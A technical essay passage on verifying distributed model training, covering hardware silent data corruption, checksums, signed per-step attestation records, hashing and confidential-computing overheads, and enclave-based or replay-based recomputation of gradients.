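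One reason is that many faults appear only rarely. If a faulty GPU gives a wrong answer in a fraction p of tests, the chance that n independent tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the GPU that went wrong in one training run out of 50, p is about 0.02. A single test would miss the fault 98% of the time, and the operator would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. The rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues confirmed appeared in about one of every 100 million repetitions, so the operator would need about 300 million tests for the same chance of finding one.

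A fault may also depend on the input values. One GPU made single-precision errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of single-precision inputs, so testing every pair on one multiplier would take about seven months at a trillion pairs per second. Meta (2025) adds that these faults depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, and that a device may fail only after months of use.

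Start-up is a particularly poor time to test for hardware faults, because a GPU that has just booted hasn't yet spent days at full load. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training can activate defects that would pass a factory test. Ma and colleagues had a faulty machine that seldom made errors when extra checks left its accelerators less busy, but computed a wrong gradient at every step when there were fewer checks. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault. It passed every test immediately afterwards, but the fault returned a month later. If worker 17 had contained that GPU, a signed boot test would have let the worker join the run.

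Repeating the test during the run would help find GPUs that have worn out since day 0. But if a GPU failed the test on day 40, the developer wouldn't know when its errors began, because earlier tests could have missed an intermittent fault.

### Checking the arithmetic itself

A program can instead check the calculations that produce the gradient. Most of them are matrix multiplications, and a checksum can test a product without repeating it. If C = AB and **1** is a column of ones, then C**1** contains the sum of each row of C, and

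C**1** = A(B**1**)

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty circuit produces 51 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 94 instead of 93, which reveals the error. For two n-by-n matrices, the usual method of computing the product takes n³ multiplications and the check takes n², so when n is 4,096 the check takes 1/4,096 as many.

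Rounding makes the check less reliable, because the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. The program has to ignore small differences, so it may miss small faults. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines, only one machine triggered frequent alarms. They suggest that many errors were too small to distinguish from rounding, that some occurred outside the matrix multiplications, and that the checks reduced the load that triggered the faults.

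Lei and colleagues partly solved the rounding problem. GPUs typically add up BF16 products in single precision, then round the result to BF16. By taking the checksum before that rounding, they could detect nearly all injected errors as large as the normal rounding difference. With a checksum of the rounded results, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large to be detected as reliably.

Their system, AEGIS, also checks calculations that training programs already repeat. To save memory, these programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with a fixed order of operations, both calculations give the same bits, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation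 while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and it reports a fault only if the results differ. ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of operations to limit the slowdown to 0.86%. AEGIS detected faults on all eight machines in the comparison with the manufacturer's diagnostics. Other methods later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, with an error in a part of the model it didn't cover.

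Another machine can also repeat a worker's computation to check it. Ma and colleagues propose a spare worker that recalculates a different worker's gradient at each step. With 1,024 workers, it would check worker 17 about once every 2.8 hours. If worker 17's GPU erred in 1% of its steps, the spare would take about 12 days on average to catch an error. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHUNTER, starts after a visible problem such as a jump in the loss. It splits the cluster in half, has both halves repeat the same steps on the same data, and compares hashes of the results. It has identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, and the affected runs could usually resume within an hour.

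These checks can catch a wrong result whatever its cause. AEGIS once flagged a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. But a checksum confirms only that C is the product of the given A and B. If someone has poisoned the data or changed the loss function, every multiplication can still be correct. A simple row checksum also misses errors that cancel out, as when (43, 50) becomes (44, 49). A random hardware fault is unlikely to do that, but an attacker who controls the program could arrange it or remove the check. A boot report that covers the checking code can confirm that worker 17 started with the check in place.

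## Attesting each training step instead of only the boot

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". Worker 17 could also sign a record for every gradient it sends, identifying the code, weights and data that produced it. The evidence would then cover the gradient that arrives on day 40 as well as the machine that booted on day 0.

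### What a record contains

For step t, the worker would sign

record(t) = ( t, H(code), H(θ_t), H(B_t), H(s_t ∥ c), H(g_t), H(record(t − 1)) )

θ_t, B_t, s_t and c are the weights, batch, seed and settings from the definition of a correct gradient, and g_t is the gradient the worker sends. With 32-byte hashes, an 8-byte step number and a 64-byte signature, a record takes up 264 bytes. All 531 million records from the 60-day run would come to about 140 GB.

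| Field | What the verifier compares it with | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key certified for worker 17 | 1 and 2 |
| Code | The reference values | 3 and 4 |
| Incoming weights | The result of the previous update | 5 |
| Batch | The data manifest and its fixed order | 5 |
| Seed and settings | The values the developer chose | 5 |
| Outgoing gradient | The gradient that worker 17 contributed | None alone, but it ties the other fields to one gradient |
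| Step number and previous record's hash | The record before | None alone, but they expose missing or rewritten records |

No field supports premise 6. If a GPU gets a multiplication wrong, the worker signs the hash of the wrong gradient.

The code field is useful only if something other than the training program fills it in. Otherwise, an attacker who alters the program in memory on day 3 could make it report the approved hash at every later step. The component that makes the records has to run where the attacker can't reach it, for example in a more privileged layer of a confidential virtual machine. It must also either measure the program's memory at each step or block changes to it. Finally, it needs access to the gradient the worker actually sends, because a tampered GPU library could hash one gradient and send another.

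### Checking one record and a chain of records

The verifier can check a single record as follows:

1. Check the signature with the key that it tied to worker 17 at boot.
2. Compare the code, seed and settings with the approved values.
3. Use the data manifest to work out which examples belong in this batch, and compare their hash with the one in the record.
4. Compare the hash of the incoming weights with those in the other workers' records for the same step, since all copies should be identical.
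5. Hash the gradient and compare the result with the record.

In a ring all-reduce, nobody receives worker 17's complete gradient, so worker 17 has to keep a copy for the fifth check.

The records form a chain, as boot measurements do under the extend rule. If someone later changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the one in record 501. An attacker who controls the signing key could sign new versions of all the records from 500 onwards, so the verifier should collect the latest hash regularly during the run. The incoming weights depend on every worker's previous gradient, so nobody can prepare a valid record before those gradients exist, and the verifier doesn't need to send a nonce every ten seconds.

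The verifier can also check that each step's weights follow from the step before. In the earlier example with four workers, both weights are 1.0 and the correct average gradient is (0.3, −0.3), so the next records should contain the hash of (0.97, 1.03). Suppose the fourth worker records its correct gradient, (0.3, −0.3), but sends (−2.1, −0.3). The weights become (1.03, 1.03), and their hash doesn't match the one the verifier calculates from the four recorded gradients. If the fourth worker also records the false gradient, every hash matches, and the verifier can find the error only by recomputing that gradient.

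This check needs the gradients themselves. For 1,024 workers and a model with 70 billion weights, they amount to 143 terabytes per step, so the verifier could do it only occasionally. The verifier also needs the optimizer's stored values, if the update rule uses any, and has to add the gradients in the same order as the workers did, because a rounding difference in the last digit would give an unrelated hash.

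The closest existing system is *Training Witnesses*, which keeps a signed chain with one record per update. Each record covers the data and the weights and optimizer values before and after the update. The verifier checks that each update starts from the values the previous one ended with, and the system replays randomly chosen updates. To save time, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of perpendicular vectors and hashes the smaller result instead of all the weights. A change that leaves this result intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect in a replay. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In the practical version, an obfuscated program signs the records, so the system relies on the trainer being unable to extract or imitate that program.

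### The time needed to hash a gradient

At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. The weights take up another 140 GB, and worker 17 would have to hash both at every step.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU can take several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100 GB model. This is consistent with a speed of 0.5 GB per second, which would take 200 seconds. A GPU can read its own memory at 1,000 GB per second or more, but hashing also requires computation, so the table below assumes a cautious 100 GB per second.

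If the CPU does the hashing, the gradient first has to leave the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link between a confidential virtual machine and one GPU.

| Operation | Assumed speed per device | 140 GB on one device | 17.5 GB on each of eight devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing on a CPU core | 0.5 GB/s | 280 s | 35 s |
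| Copying from GPU to CPU, encrypted | 10 GB/s | 14 s | 1.75 s |
| Hashing on a GPU | 100 GB/s | 1.4 s | 0.18 s |
| Reading GPU memory, the lower limit | 1,000 GB/s | 0.14 s | 0.02 s |

Eight GPUs would take about 0.35 seconds to hash the weights and the gradient, or 3.5% of a ten-second step. Eight CPU cores would take 70 seconds, so they would fall further behind with every step.

An ordinary SHA-256 calculation can't be split up, because each block depends on the result of the one before. With a hash tree, each GPU hashes its own part of the gradient, and a few more hashes combine the results into one root. AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning outsourced to a cloud provider, uses a similar method (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See*). The verifier has to divide the gradient at the same places as the workers, since a different division gives a different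 root. A worker could also hash each part of the gradient as soon as it is ready, while the GPUs are still computing the rest.

Fast hashing on a GPU doesn't prove that the GPU hashed the right data. In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara listed hardware attestation of the hashing as a future capability. This attestation depends on TDX Connect, Intel's specification for extending a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices.

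A developer could reduce the overhead by recording less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that individual chips occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that development will take one to five years.

To repeat a step, the verifier needs the actual weights, which makes storage a bigger problem than hashing. Saving 140 GB at each of 518,400 steps would take 73 petabytes. *OVIG*, a system by Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), saves evidence only at the ends of intervals of up to 2,000 steps. With 2,000-step intervals, the run would need about 36 terabytes for the weights, plus room for the optimizer's values. However, the verifier would have to replay a whole interval, and harmless rounding differences can grow during the replay.

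### The cost of confidential computing with several GPUs

Running the recording component inside a confidential virtual machine, with GPUs in confidential mode, protects it from the host. The measured slowdown depends heavily on the hardware generation and how the GPUs communicate.

| Hardware | Model | Training time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200 GPUs (Blackwell) | 41 billion weights, two-byte numbers | 1.13× |
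| Eight B200 GPUs (Blackwell) | 41 billion weights, partly one-byte numbers | 1.24× |
| Eight B200 GPUs (Blackwell) | About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 1.11× |
| Four GPUs, emulating Hopper's protection | Average of several models | 8.68× |
| Four GPUs, emulating Hopper's protection | GPT-2-XL | 41.6× |
| Four GPUs, emulating Hopper's protection | GPT-2-XL with larger transfers | 3.03× |

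The Blackwell figures come from Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same training on the same machine with protection on and off. The extra time came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Using one-byte numbers shortens the calculations but not this traffic, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step. A slowdown of 10 to 13% would add six to eight days to the 60-day run.

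The much higher figures come from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption routines to imitate it. In a ring of n GPUs, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) encryption and authentication operations per all-reduce. PyTorch divides a large gradient among many all-reduces so that it can send some parts while computing others. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Each GPU processed only one example at a time, so there was little computation to hide the delay. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the direct links between them, which slowed collective operations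 such as all-reduce by about 10% in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

Neither study measured training across several machines. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU over the slower encrypted link. If eight GPUs share a 140 GB gradient, each has to send almost 35 GB per step in a ring all-reduce across 1,024 workers. At 10 GB per second, copying that data out of the GPU takes 3.5 seconds of a ten-second step, and the incoming data has to take the same route. A new standard, TDISP, would let a confidential virtual machine use the GPU and network card directly, but it was not available on the system they tested.

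NVIDIA reports a slowdown of only about 1 to 8% when its newer B300 GPUs run a finished model, but training exchanges far more data between GPUs.

### A protected checker beside an ordinary GPU

A developer can also leave the GPUs unprotected and use a small attested component to check their work. This idea dates from when only CPUs had practical protected environments.

secureTF, which Quoc, Gregor and colleagues (2021) describe in *SECURETF*, ran the whole of training inside Intel SGX enclaves, protected areas of a CPU's memory. Training took about 14 times as long as without protection, largely because an enclave had only about 94 megabytes of fast protected memory. Quoc and colleagues concluded that secure training of deep models was not feasible on that hardware. They could have added a GPU, but only by assuming that nobody would tamper with its calculations. They also found a gap in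 the enclave's measurement, which did not include libraries that Python loaded later. secureTF therefore had to authenticate those libraries separately.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) moves the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU. The enclave chooses the batch and the random numbers, and the GPU computes the gradient. The enclave then clips the gradient, updates the weights and randomly selects some steps to recompute. Clipping limits how far one false gradient can move the model, so an attacker has to send many of them and risk a check each time.

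If an attacker corrupts 1% of the steps, checking about 690 steps at random reduces the chance of missing every corrupted one to one in a thousand. The formula is the same as for intermittent hardware faults. In a run of 10,000 steps, the enclave would need to check about 7% of them.

GOAT can also check matrix multiplications with a randomized version of the checksum described earlier. The enclave multiplies each entry in a row by a random number that the attacker doesn't know, then adds the results. In the earlier example, the correct row (43, 50) and the altered row (44, 49) had the same sum. With the multipliers 1 and 2, the sums are 43 + 100 = 143 and 44 + 98 = 142, so the enclave can detect the change.

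GOAT was 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely in the enclave. It assumes that the training data is clean, so it would not detect poisoned data in the approved corpus.

### Certified private training on ordinary GPUs

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same division of work to differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The training program clips the gradient of each example to a maximum length C, averages the results and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might leave it out and still claim to protect privacy. Ge and colleagues wanted an outside party to be able to check that claim without seeing the data.

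The protected part is an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 processors. It holds the official copy of the weights, the optimizer's values and the random seeds. Next to it is an ordinary graphics card, an RTX PRO 6000, which the system does not trust. Each step goes as follows:

1. The GPU computes the clipped and averaged gradient and commits to it by sending it to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine rejects any gradient longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding, because an average of clipped gradients can't be longer than that.
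3. It secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to check this step. If so, it recomputes the gradient in the background while training continues.
4. It sends the GPU the seed for the noise, and both apply the same update. Since the GPU has already committed to its gradient, it can't adapt the gradient to cancel the noise.
5. At the end, the virtual machine issues a certificate if every check has passed.

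The check can't require identical results, because CPUs and GPUs round differently. Any fixed tolerance would let an attacker add a small error at every step, so the virtual machine adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if their total exceeds a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the virtual machine repeats the calculation at higher precision, and it accepts only a limited number of such cases. For the GPT-2 models, errors totaling more than 9.5 times C over the whole run have a 5% chance of escaping detection. A developer who uses the tolerance τ for worker 17 could keep a similar running total.

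With a 10% check rate, the system has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, chance of detecting an attacker who sends 50 clearly false gradients. A single false gradient goes undetected 90% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this risk because in their tests, an attacker who wanted a more accurate model gained less than one percentage point from 50 altered steps on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They do not claim that other attacks with so few steps would be harmless, and they did not test backdoors.

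In eight tests with language models, training took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than on the GPU alone. Training entirely inside the virtual machine would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. The models were versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are tiny compared with a model of 70 billion weights. The virtual machine must complete its checks as fast as they arrive, so the number it has to run in parallel is at least

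check rate × time per check / time per training step

If a CPU took 1,000 times as long as worker 17's GPUs to compute a gradient, a 10% check rate would require 100 checks running at once for this worker alone.

Another attested worker could recompute the gradients much faster. The spare worker that Ma and colleagues propose checks one of the 1,024 workers at each step. If worker 17 sent false gradients in 1% of its 518,400 steps, the spare would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. With only 50 false gradients, the chance would fall to about 5%.

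### Which program ran and whether its output is right

AFTUNE separately checks whether the saved numbers are the ones that training produced, which Jin and colleagues call "stored data integrity", and whether the provider did the calculations properly, which they call "computational correctness". It uses hashes for the first check. For the second, it recomputes randomly chosen parts of the training in a protected environment on a CPU. Each part covers a few layers of the model over a few training steps, so the environment never has to hold the entire model. The provider commits to hashes of its saved results before learning which parts the customer will check, so it can't change those results afterward.

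If a worker signs the hash of the approved program together with the hash of its gradient, the verifier knows which program was supposed to have produced the gradient. Whether the gradient is correct still depends on the code being right and the hardware working. Recomputing the gradient tests the result directly, whatever the cause of an error.

Recomputation can check gradients without attested workers. Su and colleagues have a committee replay random intervals of training and compare the gradients, on the assumption that most of its members are honest. The provider posts a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. In one test, the system required 14.3% more computation than unverified training. It stopped every attack they tried, including skipped data, outdated gradients and an attack designed to stay within the check's tolerance.

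Before the run, they measure how much honest results differ between GPU types and set the tolerance accordingly. They compare the pattern of errors across the entries because the error's overall length doesn't show whether it is concentrated in a few of them. For example, if a gradient has a million entries of 0.001 and rounding changes each by 0.4%, the total error has a length of 0.004. An attacker can produce an error of the same length by changing one entry from 0.001 to −0.003. A test based only on length, like the one in the definition of a correct gradient, can't distinguish the two cases.

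OVIG can't detect changes that remain within its tolerance. Recomputation gives the right answer only if the checker has the intended program and inputs. The per-step record helps here because it fixes the weights, batch, seed and settings the checker should use.

### If worker 17 could attest every byte

Suppose worker 17 could attest every byte of its firmware, disks, memory and processor registers, continuously and with no overhead. As long as the root of trust is sound, the verifier would detect any change to the training program immediately, which would establish premise 4. It would also see the gradient leave this machine, which would establish premise 2. Every library would be measured, so the coverage part of premise 3 would hold too. To check premise 5, the verifier could compare the batch, seed and settings with the approved ones, and the weights with the other workers' copies.

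Poisoned documents already in the approved corpus would pass all these comparisons, and the gradients computed from them would still count as correct.

An approved compiler with a bug would also pass. Attesting more of its bytes would not reveal the bug, because the verifier's reference version contains it too.

If the GPU made an arithmetic error, the evidence would contain it, but the verifier would still have to recognize it. If a register holds 13 after the GPU multiplies 3 by 4, the verifier has to do the multiplication itself to know that the answer should be 12. Checking a whole gradient also requires recomputing it. The developer can publish a kernel's expected hash months in advance, but nobody knows a gradient's expected bytes until somebody computes them. To check every gradient this way, the verifier would need about as much computing power as the 1,024 workers together.

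Premise 1 would remain an assumption, because all this evidence reaches the verifier through the root of trust. An attacker who had extracted the signing key could forge a history of worker 17's memory that showed the approved program and the right batch at every step, while the real machine ran something else. More detailed evidence would not help, because the attacker could sign that too. The verifier could still expose a false gradient by recomputing it on a machine that does not depend on the stolen key.
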